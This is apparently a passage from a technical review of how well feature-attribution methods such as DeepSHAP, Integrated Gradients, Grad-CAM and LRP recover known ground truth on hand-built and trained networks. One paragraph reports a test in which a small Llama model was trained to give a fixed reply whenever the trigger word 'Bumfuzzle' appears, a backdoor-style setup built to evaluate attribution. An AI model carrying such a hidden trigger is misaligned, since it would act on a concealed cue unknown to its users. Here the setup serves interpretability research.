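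The speckled patches limit the F1 that such coarse methods can reach. If LIME highlights exactly the winning patch, half of the highlighted pixels are grey, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. This passes the test's threshold of 0.5, but only a method that scores individual pixels can do much better.

The information bottleneck limits how much information can pass through a hidden layer and finds the parts necessary for the prediction. Extremal perturbation looks for the region of a fixed size, here 10% of the picture, that best preserves the output when everything else is blurred. If the winning colour fills only 4% of the picture, the region must include other pixels, so its precision cannot exceed 0.4. Blurring also mixes colours, and the network treats most mixtures as unfamiliar.

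Integrated Gradients and occlusion both depend on the baseline colour that replaces a pixel. Zhang and colleagues first used black, (0, 0, 0), a common default that looks almost the same as the true background. But black is out of distribution for this network, and Integrated Gradients gave the grey background random positive and negative scores. A baseline of (20, 20, 20) markedly raised the precision of both methods.

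Occlusion still fell short with the right baseline, partly because it covers 5 by 5 pixels at a time and so mixes coloured and grey ones. Another reason is that, according to the appendix, it measures the winning colour's logit. For that output, the correct score of a losing colour's pixel is 0, but the ground truth assigns it −1.

The methods rank differently on the researchers' other network, where the information bottleneck beat only the two baselines, a random map and a uniform one. Two hand-built networks can reveal particular weaknesses in the methods, but they are a poor basis for a general ranking.

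### DeepSHAP finds the pixels but confuses their signs

When Zhang and colleagues ignored signs, DeepSHAP had high precision and recall. It gave scores to the coloured pixels and mostly not to the background. But when they compared positive scores with the winning colour and negative scores with the losing colours, precision and recall were low for both. DeepSHAP often gave a negative score to a pixel that raised the probability and a positive score to one that lowered it. Even neighbouring pixels with similar colours could get opposite signs.

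Rescaling the maps cannot fully explain this. It can make tiny negative scores look large, but it cannot change how the positive scores are distributed, and too many of the positive scores lay on pixels of the losing colours.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP can identify relevant features if one ignores the signs. This fits the workshop example, where the Rescale rule gave the frames a score of −2 although their Shapley value was +1. But in that example, two inputs partly cancelled inside a ReLU. The colour counter only adds, so it is not obvious why the same rule should fail on it.

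### Could the black baseline explain the wrong signs?

The appendix reports that DeepSHAP was used to explain the probability after softmax, with an all-zero (black) baseline, although the network's true background was (20, 20, 20). Integrated Gradients was run a second time with the right baseline, but the paper reports no such run for DeepSHAP.

In the black picture, the extra channels are on at all 50,176 pixels. In the actual picture they are off everywhere, because it contains only familiar colours. Compared with the black picture, each pixel of the winning colour therefore adds 1 to its colour's count and removes whatever the extra channels had added at that position. If the random connections had added 0.4 at one pixel and 1.7 at its neighbour, the two pixels would contribute 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 and 1 − 1.7 = −0.7 to the logit. Both scores are correct relative to the black picture despite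 their opposite signs, so even an exact Shapley value would count as wrong here.

With the true baseline, the Rescale rule's scores can be calculated by hand. For an orange pixel, the sum inside the orange detector rises from −2 to 1, and the detector's output rises from 0 to 1. The multiplier is 1/3, so the red, green and blue values score 1/3 each, or 1 in total. Inside the counter, every unit starts at 0 and ends at zero or above, because a ReLU would set a negative sum to 0 and make the count wrong. The multiplier of each active unit is therefore 1, and the pixel adds exactly 1 to the orange logit and 0 to the others. By this calculation, DeepSHAP should get this network's logits exactly right. Any remaining sign errors would have to come from the softmax step or the software.

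This makes the black baseline a likely cause of the wrong signs, but it is then unclear why DeepSHAP mostly left the background pixels unscored. Those pixels also differ from black, so the extra channels should have given them scores too. In the example, two grey pixels at the same positions would score −0.4 and −1.7. Integrated Gradients did score the background, but DeepSHAP's scores stayed mostly on the coloured pixels, and its precision was high when signs were ignored.

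Zhang and colleagues write in one version of the paper that SHAP and Integrated Gradients are sensitive to the baseline because of unfamiliar colours. They also tested a variant of the network that an appendix heading labels as free of this effect, where a black baseline should do no harm. However, the text under that heading contradicts the label by saying that the extra channels are still present. DeepSHAP came third of eight on this variant, just ahead of Integrated Gradients, but the caption says that the ranking ignores signs. The researchers also plot signed results for the variant but draw no conclusion from them about DeepSHAP.

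A direct test would run DeepSHAP on the original pictures with (20, 20, 20) as the baseline, once for the winning logit and once for its probability:

- **Both runs give the right signs:** The black baseline caused the errors.
- **Only the logit run does:** The problem lies in how the software handles softmax.
- **Neither does:** The implementation does something that the published rule does not predict for this network.

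For the logit, an attribution is right if it gives the winning colour a positive score and everything else zero. The second outcome is a real possibility, because other researchers later found an error of this kind in a popular library.

The original result is still a useful warning for users, because black baselines are common and nobody knows which colour, if any, means "absent" in a trained network. But the experiment tested DeepSHAP with an unsuitable baseline, so it doesn't show that DeepSHAP gets signs wrong when the baseline is right.

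### Why the single-colour task doesn't settle the question

Zhang and colleagues built a second network that counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30, so 100 white pixels give 10. Black really is the background in this task, and DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation all reached the best possible precision and recall on nearly every picture.

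The Rescale rule handles the remainder task correctly, even though the output climbs from 0 to 29 and then drops back. The counter passes a single number to the rest of the network, so completeness requires the multiplier to be the change in output divided by the change in count. The output is 0 when the count is 0 and 10 when the count is 100, so the multiplier is 0.1 and every white pixel scores 0.1. After rescaling, this score is exactly 1, which matches the ground truth.

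The task cannot test signs, because the ground truth contains no negative features. The output is also never below zero, so if all white pixels get equal scores and the scores add up to the output, none of them can be negative. DeepSHAP's success therefore shows that it can locate pixels when the baseline is right, but doesn't show whether it can distinguish pixels that raise the output from pixels that lower it.

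The ground truth has a small flaw when the number of white pixels is a multiple of 30. With 90 white pixels, for example, the remainder is 0, the same as for the black picture, so both the Rescale rule and the Shapley value give every white pixel a score of 0. Each of these pixels still counts as relevant in the ground truth, which is right in one sense, since removing a single pixel raises the output from 0 to 29. This conflict may account for some of the few pictures on which the methods did badly.

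### Unit tests for single behaviours

Software developers use unit tests to check one function at a time. Lee and colleagues apply this idea to attribution methods in XAI-Units, the collection of small networks introduced earlier. Most of these networks have ten input features. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary network with three hidden layers on data from each task.

The table shows the mean squared error between the scores and the ground truth for three of the tests, averaged over five runs. Each cell gives the hand-set network's error first and the trained network's second.

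| Method | Cancellation | Interaction | Meaningful zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 11.899 / 0.953 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.345 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.000 / 0.089 | 0.000 / 0.351 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.000 / 0.218 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.000 / 0.301 |
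| LIME (linear) | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.000 / 0.247 |
| *Network's own prediction error* | 0.000 / 0.160 | 0.000 / 0.032 | 0.000 / 1.100 |

This measure takes sign into account but mixes it with magnitude. If the true score is 0.8, a score of −0.1 has the wrong sign and a score of 1.7 has the right one, yet both have a squared error of 0.81.

**Cancellation.** Some features cancel the effect of others. Lee and colleagues give the example of a medical model that treats a normal temperature as a good sign, unless the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. A simplified version of such a network is

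f = ReLU(0.8x − 100c)

where c = 1 cancels x. With x = 1 and c = 1 the output is 0, as it is at the baseline (0, 0). The ReLU is off, so gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule all give both features a score of 0. Completeness holds, but the map hides two strong influences that happen to cancel. By Lee and colleagues' definition, x should score +0.8 and c should score −0.8.

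The Shapley value and DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule both give +0.4 and −0.4. The signs are right, but the sizes are half what the test requires. Lee and colleagues' definition adds x first, when nothing cancels it, and c second, while the Shapley value averages over both orders. In this example, the Shapley value's squared error is a quarter that of the gradient-based methods. In the actual test, it was a little under a third.

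KernelSHAP also estimates Shapley values, by fitting a weighted linear model to altered inputs, but its error was more than eight times that of Shapley value sampling. Lee and colleagues attribute this error to the linear model, which they say cannot represent cancellation well. But with enough samples, KernelSHAP reaches the same Shapley values even for nonlinear models, so the error seems more likely to come from using too few samples.

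In the **interaction** test, a feature that is either 0 or 1 changes the weight of another feature. Lee and colleagues mention a credit model in which the importance of salary depends on whether the client is young or old. Suppose salary has a weight of 1 when the age feature is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The output for a client with a salary of 2 and an age feature of 1 is then −2.

| | Salary | Age |
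|---|---|---|
| Age first, then salary (the test's ground truth) | −2 | 0 |
| Salary first, then age | +2 | −4 |
| Shapley value | 0 | −2 |

The sign of the salary's attribution depends on the order in which features are added. XAI-Units adds the switching feature first in the interaction test, but adds the cancelling feature last in the cancellation test. If Lee and colleagues had added the switching feature last too, the gradient-based methods would not have got their perfect 0.000 for interaction. The interaction test therefore shows which convention a method follows more than whether the method is right.

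**Meaningful zeros.** A value of zero can be informative, such as a heart rate of 0, but methods that multiply by the input always give such a feature a score of 0. This test is meant to expose that flaw. However, the appendix defines a feature's true score as the effect of replacing it with 0. A feature that is already 0 therefore has a true score of 0, so the test doesn't reward the nonzero score that Lee and colleagues say a good method should return. The test instead measures the effect of features with other values. Gradient times input did badly on these, probably because the slope at one point is a poor guide to a network with sudden jumps.

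### A softmax error in a widely used library

Another XAI-Units test uses the network in which some features add the same amount to every logit and should therefore score 0. The error is the average squared score that a method gives these features. DeepLIFT had an unexpectedly high error of 62.9, with large differences between runs, while every other method in the comparison had an error of 0.000.

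Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum's implementation. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining logits and suggest subtracting a feature's average contribution across all classes. Captum did the reverse, subtracting the average when a user explained probabilities but not when a user explained logits.

| What the researchers explained | Error |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, library default | 62.9 |
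| Logits | 0.991 |
| Logits, with the average subtracted | 0.000 |

The middle result is correct for the logit being explained, because a feature that adds 1 to every logit contributes 1 to that one. Subtracting the feature's average contribution across the logits, which is also 1, gives 0, the correct value for the probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues explained probabilities in their DeepSHAP experiment, and Captum's version of DeepSHAP builds on the same DeepLIFT code. If they used Captum, the misplaced subtraction affected their scores too. But it would change the scores of all pixels of one colour in the same way, so it could not by itself give opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour.

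A June 2026 copy of Captum's code splits a softmax written as a function call into a shift, an exponential, a sum and a division, and applies a separate rule to each. This may not help if the softmax is a separate module of the network. Users can test their own version by adding a feature that raises all logits equally and checking whether its score for a probability is zero.

### How much can an artificial network tell us about real ones?

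The obvious objection is that nobody uses networks like these. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones. Zhang and colleagues reply that their test is only meant to refute. They define a method as faithful for a class of networks F if

M(f) ≥ γ for every network f in F

where M measures the agreement with the ground truth and γ is the pass mark. One network below the pass mark is enough to disprove this.

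The logic is sound, but how much it matters depends on what F contains. If F includes every network made of convolutions and ReLUs, it includes the colour counter and the workshop function, on which several popular methods give the frames a negative sign. Few practical methods could meet a standard that covers all such networks. Users are more likely to care about trained networks, and it is uncertain whether the colour counter resembles those.

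Zhang and colleagues point to the size and structure of their networks. One has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, compared with 10 layers and about 1.2 million parameters for ResNet-8, a small standard image network. But similar size doesn't imply similar behaviour. If one colour value of a pixel changes from 127 to 126, the pixel's detector no longer detects it, while a useful image classifier has to tolerate such small changes.

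This is a particular problem for Integrated Gradients. On the straight path from the grey background to the orange pixel, the orange detector stays at 0 until the last 1/362 of the way. If the software samples the slope at ten points, at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% of the path, it gets zero every time and gives the pixel no credit. The path also passes through colours the network doesn't normally receive, even when it normally receives the colours at both ends. DeepSHAP compares only the two ends, so with the true baseline it would avoid both problems.

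XAI-Units allows a more direct comparison because it also includes networks trained on the same tasks. On the cancellation task, the error of Integrated Gradients was 0.175 on the hand-set network and 0.060 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer signals disappear completely. On the interaction task, the error rose from 0.000 on the hand-set network to 0.084 on the trained ones, while that of Shapley value sampling hardly changed. A likely reason is that the switching feature is always 0 or 1 in the data, and Shapley value sampling uses only those values, but the path of Integrated Gradients passes through values such as 0.5, where training does not constrain the network.

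So a hand-set network can make a method look better or worse than it is in practice. The trained networks are also an imperfect check, because they had not fully learned the tasks. Their prediction error on cancellation was 0.160, larger than most of the attribution errors in that column. Some attributions counted as errors may therefore correctly describe a network that works differently from the formula.

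Lee and colleagues also tested transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained these networks instead of setting their weights by hand, so the ground truth is less certain. In one test, networks classified shapes and dinosaur pictures on textured backgrounds, with every combination equally common so that the background gave no clue. Integrated Gradients placed 95% of its attribution on the object for a convolutional network, but 68% for a vision transformer. The researchers suggest that the transformer may actually use more of the background, since it can combine information from any part of the picture. The measure uses absolute values, so it doesn't test whether the signs are right.

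A test on text used a small Llama model trained to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". The score compared the attribution on that word with the positive attribution on the rest of the prompt. Removing one word at a time scored only 0.078, and Integrated Gradients scored −0.006. In a second version, trained harder on the trigger, the scores rose to 1.000 and 0.040. The harder training made the ground truth more reliable, but it cut accuracy on school maths problems to 8%, from about 50% for the original model.

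## How well do the methods find the right inputs in trained networks?

In August 2026, *Does Explainability Transfer?* compared 13 attribution methods on eight trained image networks, using 1,000 photographs with exact outlines of the objects in them. Several methods looked almost perfect on a common but lenient measure. On a stricter one, no method put more than 60% of its attribution on the object, compared with 18% for a random map.

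### Thirteen methods on eight networks

One of the eight networks, ResNet-50, is convolutional, so each of its early units receives input from only a small part of the picture. The other seven are vision transformers or related designs. A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and uses attention, an operation in which each patch receives information from other patches in amounts that depend on the picture. In ViT-B/16, the original design, every patch can receive information from every other patch. Swin-B limits attention to small windows, and EfficientViT uses linear attention, a formula that requires less computation.

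For each photograph, the researchers explained the network's predicted class. They took the absolute value of every score and rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, so the results test the location of the scores but not their signs.

The lenient measure is the pointing game, scored with a box around each object. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods that apply to it scored at least 0.92, and Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on three of the other networks. But a random point scores 0.61. The stricter measure, computed for six methods, is the share of the attribution inside the object's exact outline. The table gives the box score and then the outline score for four of the networks.

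| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 / 0.44 | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
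| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| *Random* | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 |

VarGrad scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies between noisy copies of the picture, so its scores are never negative. It ties with or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks by the outline measure, but Grad-CAM usually leads by the box measure.

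The highest outline score in the study, 0.60, is far better than chance. For an object of average size, it means a pixel on the object gets about seven times as much attribution as a background pixel. At a score of 0.44 the ratio is about 3.6, and at 0.27 it is only 1.7.

Grad-CAM could hardly do much better, because on most of these networks it computes a grid of 7 by 7 cells and enlarges it to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes each cell 32 pixels wide. A square object of average size is about 95 pixels wide and almost always touches 4 by 4 cells. If a map spread its attribution evenly over exactly those cells, only 55% of it would lie on the object, even if the network used only the object. Methods that score single pixels don't have this limitation. Taking absolute values lowers their results instead, because small positive and negative scores in the background then all count as attribution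 outside the object.

### Do rankings carry over to other networks?

A method that does well on ResNet-50 may not do well on another network. The researchers ranked the methods on each network by the box measure and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT was 0.17.

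This probably overstates the disagreement. On ResNet-50, several methods score within a few hundredths of each other near the top of the scale, so the order among them means little. In the study's significance test, the best-ranked method, SmoothGrad, differed significantly only from the absolute gradient and gradient times input. The networks also range in size from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so we can't attribute every difference to the type of attention.

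Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT is too large to dismiss in this way, and it shows up in both measures. The researchers attribute it to the linear attention, which lets every position in the last layer draw on the whole image, so that a position in Grad-CAM's grid no longer corresponds to one place in the image. That can't be the full explanation, because attention in ViT-B/16 also spans the whole image and Grad-CAM works well there. They also found that the last layer's activity was much more evenly spread in EfficientViT than in Swin-B, but they checked this on only 20 images.

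Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, weights each position using second and third derivatives. Its formula divides by a sum that can be near zero, which the researchers argue happens when attention connects all patches at once. When they slightly altered 100 pictures, the Grad-CAM++ maps for ViT-B/16 changed drastically on some of them, while those for Swin-B stayed as stable as Grad-CAM's. This instability is consistent with Grad-CAM++'s box score of 0.49 on ViT-B/16, which is below chance.

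Most of the box scores on five of the networks (PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT-v2 and the two sizes of EfficientViT) may come from only 50 images, although the paper states that it computed every measure on 1,000. Of the 55 box scores on these networks, 53 are even hundredths, such as 0.88 or 0.92. With 1,000 images, about half should be odd. With 50, each image would count for 0.02, so every score would be even. If most of these scores do come from 50 images, Grad-CAM's 0.70 on the smaller EfficientViT has a standard error of about 0.06 and is not clearly better than chance. The outline scores don't show this pattern, which is another reason to prefer them.

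### Propagation rules made for attention

Attention is difficult for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the picture. Suppose a unit gives weight 0.7 to the value 3 from patch A and weight 0.3 to the value 1 from patch B, so its output is 2.1 + 0.3 = 2.4. The simplest rule treats the weights as constants and assigns relevance of 2.1 to A and 0.3 to B. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, assigns only half of the relevance to the values, so A's value gets 1.05 and B's gets 0.15. It traces the other 1.2 back through the calculation that produced the weights.

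If patch C influences the result only by raising the attention weight of patch A, a rule that treats attention weights as constant gives C no credit, while AttnLRP can give it some.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* could run AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16, because nobody has published AttnLRP rules for the kinds of attention in the other networks. AttnLRP's box score was 0.83, about the same as SmoothGrad's 0.85 and below Grad-CAM's 0.93. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through the layers and does not depend on which class the network chose, scored 0.64, close to chance.

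*Playing the network backward* reports a better result for AttnLRP. It also tested ViT-B/16, on 565 photographs from 50 classes, after choosing the best settings for each method on 50 other photographs. In this test, both measures use exact outlines.

| Method | Share inside the outline | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 0.706 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 |
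| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.644 | 0.873 |
| The paper's new LRP variant | 0.711 | 0.825 |

The gamma rule is a form of LRP that gives extra weight to positive connections. KernelSHAP's 0.961 is due in large part to the ties described earlier, which occur because it gives every pixel in a region the same score.

The score of 0.711 doesn't show that a method has exceeded the 60% limit, because the two studies used different photographs. Even the plain gradient scored higher here (0.411) than the absolute gradient did on the same network in the other study (0.30).

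The new variant adds a setting called temperature, τ, to the alpha-beta rule. The ordinary rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions, while the variant first raises each contribution to the power 1/τ. For example, two positive contributions of 3 and 1 get 75% and 25% of the relevance at τ = 1, but 94% and 6% at τ = 0.4. Repeated over many layers, this concentrates the map on a few patches, which is how the variant reaches its localisation score.

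Lowering the temperature τ from 1 to 0.3, with the other settings near their best values, raised the share inside the outline from 0.461 to 0.723. The network didn't change, so its reliance on the object can't have grown. The map became sharper, and sharp maps of centred objects score well. The paper warns that sharper maps can leave out evidence the network uses outside the outline, and that the broader maps at high temperature also highlight surroundings the network used. The older LRP rules did better than the new variant when the researchers removed high-scoring pixels and watched the output.

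The variant's advantage in localisation does not seem to come from tuning on one dataset. On a second photo dataset, Pascal VOC, the researchers kept the variant's settings and re-tuned all its competitors. The variant still led, with 0.459 against 0.413 for the best competitor. On ResNet-50 its lead was small, 0.719 against 0.711 for the gamma rule.

We can't assume these results hold for text. In Lee and colleagues' test on a small language model, Integrated Gradients largely missed the trigger word, although it has a box score of 0.92 on ResNet-50. *Playing the network backward* leaves other kinds of data to future work.

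### The same picture, two networks

The tests so far assume that the network uses the part of the image inside the object's outline. Yang and Kim (2019) weakened this assumption in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They built pairs of networks in which they knew that an object mattered more to one network than to the other, without trying to establish how much it mattered to either.

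One test uses pictures of 10 kinds of cut-out objects pasted into 10 kinds of scenes, with 1,000 pictures for each of the 100 combinations. One ResNet-50 was trained to name the object and another to name the scene. Each kind of object appears equally often in each kind of scene, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

Yang and Kim checked that training had worked as intended. The object network was right on 91.1% of the full pictures and 93.1% of those with the scene replaced by plain grey. When the object was missing, it was right on 9.7%, no better than guessing. The scene network was right on 94.0% of the full pictures, 95.5% without the object and 9.8% without the scene.

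A good method should therefore give a pasted dog much more attribution for the object network than for the scene network. Among the methods that score pixels, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference. Guided Backpropagation showed little difference, and its maps traced the dog's edges whether or not the network used the dog.

A finer version of the test used ten scene networks. In the training pictures for the first, dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, so a dog was a good clue to the scene. In those for the last, dogs appeared in every kind of scene and gave nothing away. Removing the dog from pictures of bamboo forests reduced the first network's accuracy from 97% to 78%, and the last one's only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog followed these drops closely, and the other pixel-scoring methods changed far less. (The ten networks really form two groups. Removing the dog cost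 the first six between 14 and 21 percentage points and the other four at most 2.)

Two further tests compare pictures instead of networks. In one, the scene network is given the same scene with and without a pasted object. The object is of no use to the network, so it should get less attribution than the part of the scene it covers. Random regions pass this test half the time. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best.

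In the other test, Yang and Kim added a dog to a picture and adjusted the dog's pixels until the network's logits were almost the same as before. They expected the attribution in that region to stay about the same too. With most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, the attribution changed by more than 10% in over 80% of the pictures. Yang and Kim see this as a reason to doubt multiplying gradients by the input, which tends to make a visible object show up in the map whether or not it matters to the network's output.

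That last result deserves less weight, because Yang and Kim kept only positive scores. Suppose the region's pixels contributed +2 and 0 to the logit before the dog was added, and +6 and −4 afterwards. The total is 2 both times, so the logit hasn't changed, and a signed map that reports these four numbers is correct. But the test counts an error because the positive scores have tripled. This affects Grad-CAM less, because it sums positive and negative evidence within each large cell before discarding anything.

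Yang and Kim tested only ResNet-50 networks. Grad-CAM did well on them, as one would also expect from the 2026 results. Yang and Kim's recommendation of Grad-CAM doesn't extend to EfficientViT.

### A patch that changes the answer

Researchers can also add the relevant feature after training. An adversarial patch is a small square of pixels optimised to change the network's answer when pasted into a picture. If the answer changes, the patch caused the change, so the attribution map for the altered picture should highlight the patch.

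*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) compares 14 methods on this test and many others. If the patch covers k pixels, the test selects the k highest-scoring pixels and computes their intersection over union with the patch. With ResNet-18 networks, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP covered the patch significantly better than the other methods, including DeepSHAP, on all three collections of large photographs.

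The researchers suggest that much of the difference comes from how coarse the maps are. Grad-CAM enlarges a small grid and KernelSHAP scores whole regions of the picture, so both produce compact blobs, which easily cover a square patch when they are in the right place. DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Expected Gradients produce fine-grained maps, and such a map scores only 0.43 even when 60% of its top pixels are on the patch.

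Signs may add to the problem. Gevaert and colleagues average a pixel's three colour scores and keep the sign. If a tenth of the patch's pixels lower the logit of the new class, a correct map ranks them at the bottom, so the method can't get a perfect score. This wouldn't affect a coarse method that doesn't score pixels individually. Whether adversarial patches contain many such pixels is an open question.

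The comparison also shows whether it helps to average DeepLIFT over many baselines, as DeepSHAP does. To test this, the researchers counted the images on which each method beat the other, mostly using measures based on removing or inserting pixels.

- On ImageNet, DeepSHAP won on 60 to 80% of the images by most measures.
- On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, the two methods were much closer.
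- On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT won on a majority of the images by almost every measure.

Both methods used the Rescale rule, so only the baselines can explain the difference. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that users should run such comparisons on their own data before using the slower method. They mention medical imaging, where doctors want to know which regions of a radiograph led to a prediction.

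### Why do the benchmarks name different winners?

| Test | What counts as right | What earns a high score | Leading methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Kim | A pasted object matters more to one network than to another | A large difference between two maps | Grad-CAM |
| Gevaert and colleagues | An adversarial patch | Covering the whole patch | Grad-CAM, KernelSHAP |
| *Does Explainability Transfer?*, boxes | A box around the object | One well-placed pixel | Grad-CAM on most networks, SmoothGrad or occlusion on the rest |
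| *Does Explainability Transfer?*, outlines | The object's outline | Little attribution elsewhere | Grad-CAM or VarGrad |
| *Playing the network backward*, outlines on ViT-B/16 | The object's outline | Little attribution elsewhere | Its own LRP variants, then AttnLRP and the gamma rule |

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. In *Playing the network backward*, KernelSHAP had the best pointing-game score of all the methods, but a smaller share of its attribution fell inside the object's outline than with AttnLRP or the gamma rule on the same network and photographs. Its highest-scoring region usually touches the object, but the rest of its attribution is spread widely. The pointing-game score suits someone who wants a quick pointer to the main evidence, but someone who wants to know what else the network used needs the share inside the outline.

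Another part of the difference in scores comes from comparing methods at different depths of the network. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, while Integrated Gradients traces the calculation back to individual pixels. Arras and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM is close to gradient times input computed at that last layer. In ResNet-50, Grad-CAM puts 58% of its attribution on the object and gradient times input puts 44% there. Some of that gap therefore comes from the choice of layer rather than the quality of the formula.

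Rao and colleagues therefore run all methods at the same layers, which makes the formulas easier to compare. They kept this setting in a longer version of the work, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). Using the same layers doesn't help a user who needs to know which pixels mattered, because a good map of the last layer may still point to the wrong place in the picture, as Grad-CAM's results on EfficientViT suggest.

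The results also depend on tuning. *Does Explainability Transfer?* ran each method in one standard configuration. Arras and colleagues wanted to know what each method can do at best, so they chose the best way to merge the colour channels and tried SmoothGrad with all 80 combinations of five noise levels, four sample sizes and four versions of the formula. They also left out pictures for which Grad-CAM returned a blank map, so some of its failures weren't counted. A user without ground truth can't search for the best setting this way, so such results are closer to an upper limit than to what the user will get.

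Researchers also disagree about whether maps for different classes ought to differ. Yang and Kim favor methods whose maps change with the task, and grid tests like Rao and colleagues' give higher scores to maps that pick out one class among several. Arras and colleagues consider this demand somewhat overstated for ordinary image classifiers. Such a network detects every feature it has learned, whatever the class, and separates the classes only in its last layer. If most of the calculation is the same for "dog" and "cat", similar maps for the two may be accurate. They prefer to test maps on networks that answer questions about a picture, because the question changes the calculation. The network has to process a scene differently for a question about the cyan sphere than for one about the brown cube, so good maps for the two questions have to differ.

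Arras and colleagues' objection applies when someone compares the maps for two classes of a single classifier, but not to Yang and Kim's main test, because that test compares two separately trained networks, which have no last layer in common.

### Could a low score be correct?

A low outline score, such as a share of 0.44 on the object, could mean that the method failed or that the network really does use the background, like the wolf classifier that relied on snow. *Does Explainability Transfer?* can't rule out the second explanation, because its photographs show objects in their usual surroundings.

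The defence has a limit, though. On EfficientViT-B2, VarGrad puts 57% of its attribution on the object and Grad-CAM 27%, for the same network and the same photographs. However much the network uses the background, it does so equally in both cases. Context can explain why all methods score below 1, but it can't explain why they differ from each other. (They could differ because they measure different things, since VarGrad tracks how unstable a gradient is and Grad-CAM estimates a contribution. But then at least one of them isn't measuring what a user takes "importance" to mean.)

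Some designs remove the excuse altogether. Rao and colleagues' disconnected grid does so, but only with a modified network.

Yang and Kim measure a network's use of context directly, without altering the network. Their object network did slightly better when grey replaced the scene, so an attribution map that highlights the bamboo for that network is hard to defend. Anyone with object outlines can run a similar check on an ordinary classifier by greying out the backgrounds and measuring how far accuracy falls. If accuracy hardly falls, the network can classify the objects without the background, though it may still have used the background when it was present.

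Arras and colleagues instead rely on the grey floor in their pictures, which is uninformative. The pictures and the network stay as they were in training, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the result. For the 39,761 simple questions, they score every map against a narrow mask containing only the object the question is about and a wide mask containing all objects in the scene. The wide mask is a weak check, because a map fails it only if its attribution falls on the empty floor.

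They also placed objects close together and let them overlap, which makes it harder for a network to infer an object's shape from the empty space around it. But solid objects under a lamp cast shadows on the floor, outside their outlines, and a network could learn something about an object's shape from its shadow. In that case, a little attribution on the floor would be right even here.

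## How often is the sign right in trained networks?

There is much less evidence on whether attributions get the sign right than on whether they find the inputs a network uses. Benchmarks on photographs cover many methods and networks, but most take absolute values or drop negative scores. Only a few studies compare signed scores from trained networks with an independent answer. Most of those use small networks and report correlations instead of counting correct signs.

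### A climate task with known contributions

To know the true sign of every contribution, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, made up the function that their network had to learn. Each input is a world map of sea surface temperatures with 458 cells, and each cell holds the difference from the usual temperature for the time of year. The output stands for the climate of some region and is a sum of separate effects:

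F = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each function Cᵢ is piecewise linear and equals 0 when cell i has its usual temperature. Cell i therefore contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) relative to a baseline of zero, whatever the values of the other cells.

The researchers generated a million maps with the same correlations between regions as real ocean data, and trained a fully connected network on 900,000 of them. On the other 100,000, the network explained slightly more than 99% of the variation in the output, compared with 65% for linear regression. For each test map, they calculated the correlation between the signed attribution scores and the true contributions.

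| Method | Average correlation with the true contributions |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | about 0 |
| Gradient times input | about 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 0.8 |
| LRP, epsilon rule with ε = 0 | about 0.8 |
| Occlusion, one cell at a time | about 0.8 |

With a correlation of 0.8, about 80% of the signs may be right here, although a correlation doesn't generally equal the share of correct signs. If scores and contributions followed a joint normal distribution centered on zero, their signs would agree with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which is 0.80 for r = 0.8. Most of the wrong signs would belong to small contributions.

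A slope tends to have the same sign as the contribution where the sea is warmer than usual and the opposite sign where it is colder. The two cases are equally common, so the gradient's correlation is about 0.

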